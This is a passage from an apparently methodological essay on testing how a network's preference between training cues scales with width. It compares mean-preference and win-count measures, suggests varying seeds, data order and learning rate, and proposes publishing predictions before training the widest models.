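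Measuring the strength of each run's preference takes fewer runs than counting which cue wins. At width 256, about 25 runs would put the mean two standard errors below zero, while a count of wins would need about 41. Researchers should still look at the full distribution, in case the runs split into two groups as Zhao and colleagues' models did. If half the runs had a preference of 2 and the other half −2, the mean would be 0, which matches none of the runs. Researchers would then need to extrapolate the share of runs in each group instead.

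Some runs should vary just the starting weights and others just the data order, because theory predicts only that the variation from starting weights will shrink as width increases.

The test should also vary the learning rate at each width. Rates near the best one often give almost the same loss, but the preference may vary more among them. The framework of Ghosh and colleagues works for any single number measured after training, so researchers could plot the preference against the learning rate just as they plot the loss. The plots would show whether the preference follows the same curve at each width, and whether a modest error in the learning rate changes the preference more than a large change in width does.

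Recording the preference throughout each run takes little extra compute. The path dependence post describes a possible tradeoff between predicting a large run's outcome from a check halfway through and predicting it from a separate small run. If small accidents early in training decide the outcome, the halfway check should be reliable, but the small run won't be. If training reaches the same outcome regardless, the small run is a better guide, while the halfway check could miss a late change. The post leaves open whether this tradeoff is real, and commenters suggest that the answer varies between training methods.

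Finally, the researchers should publish a prediction for the widest networks before training them. In the two-cue example, extrapolating from the narrow widths predicts that about 18 of 20 runs at width 4,096 will follow A, while assuming the result from width 256 still holds predicts about 7. Twenty runs would easily distinguish between the two predictions, and repeating this for every pair of cues would show how often extrapolation works.
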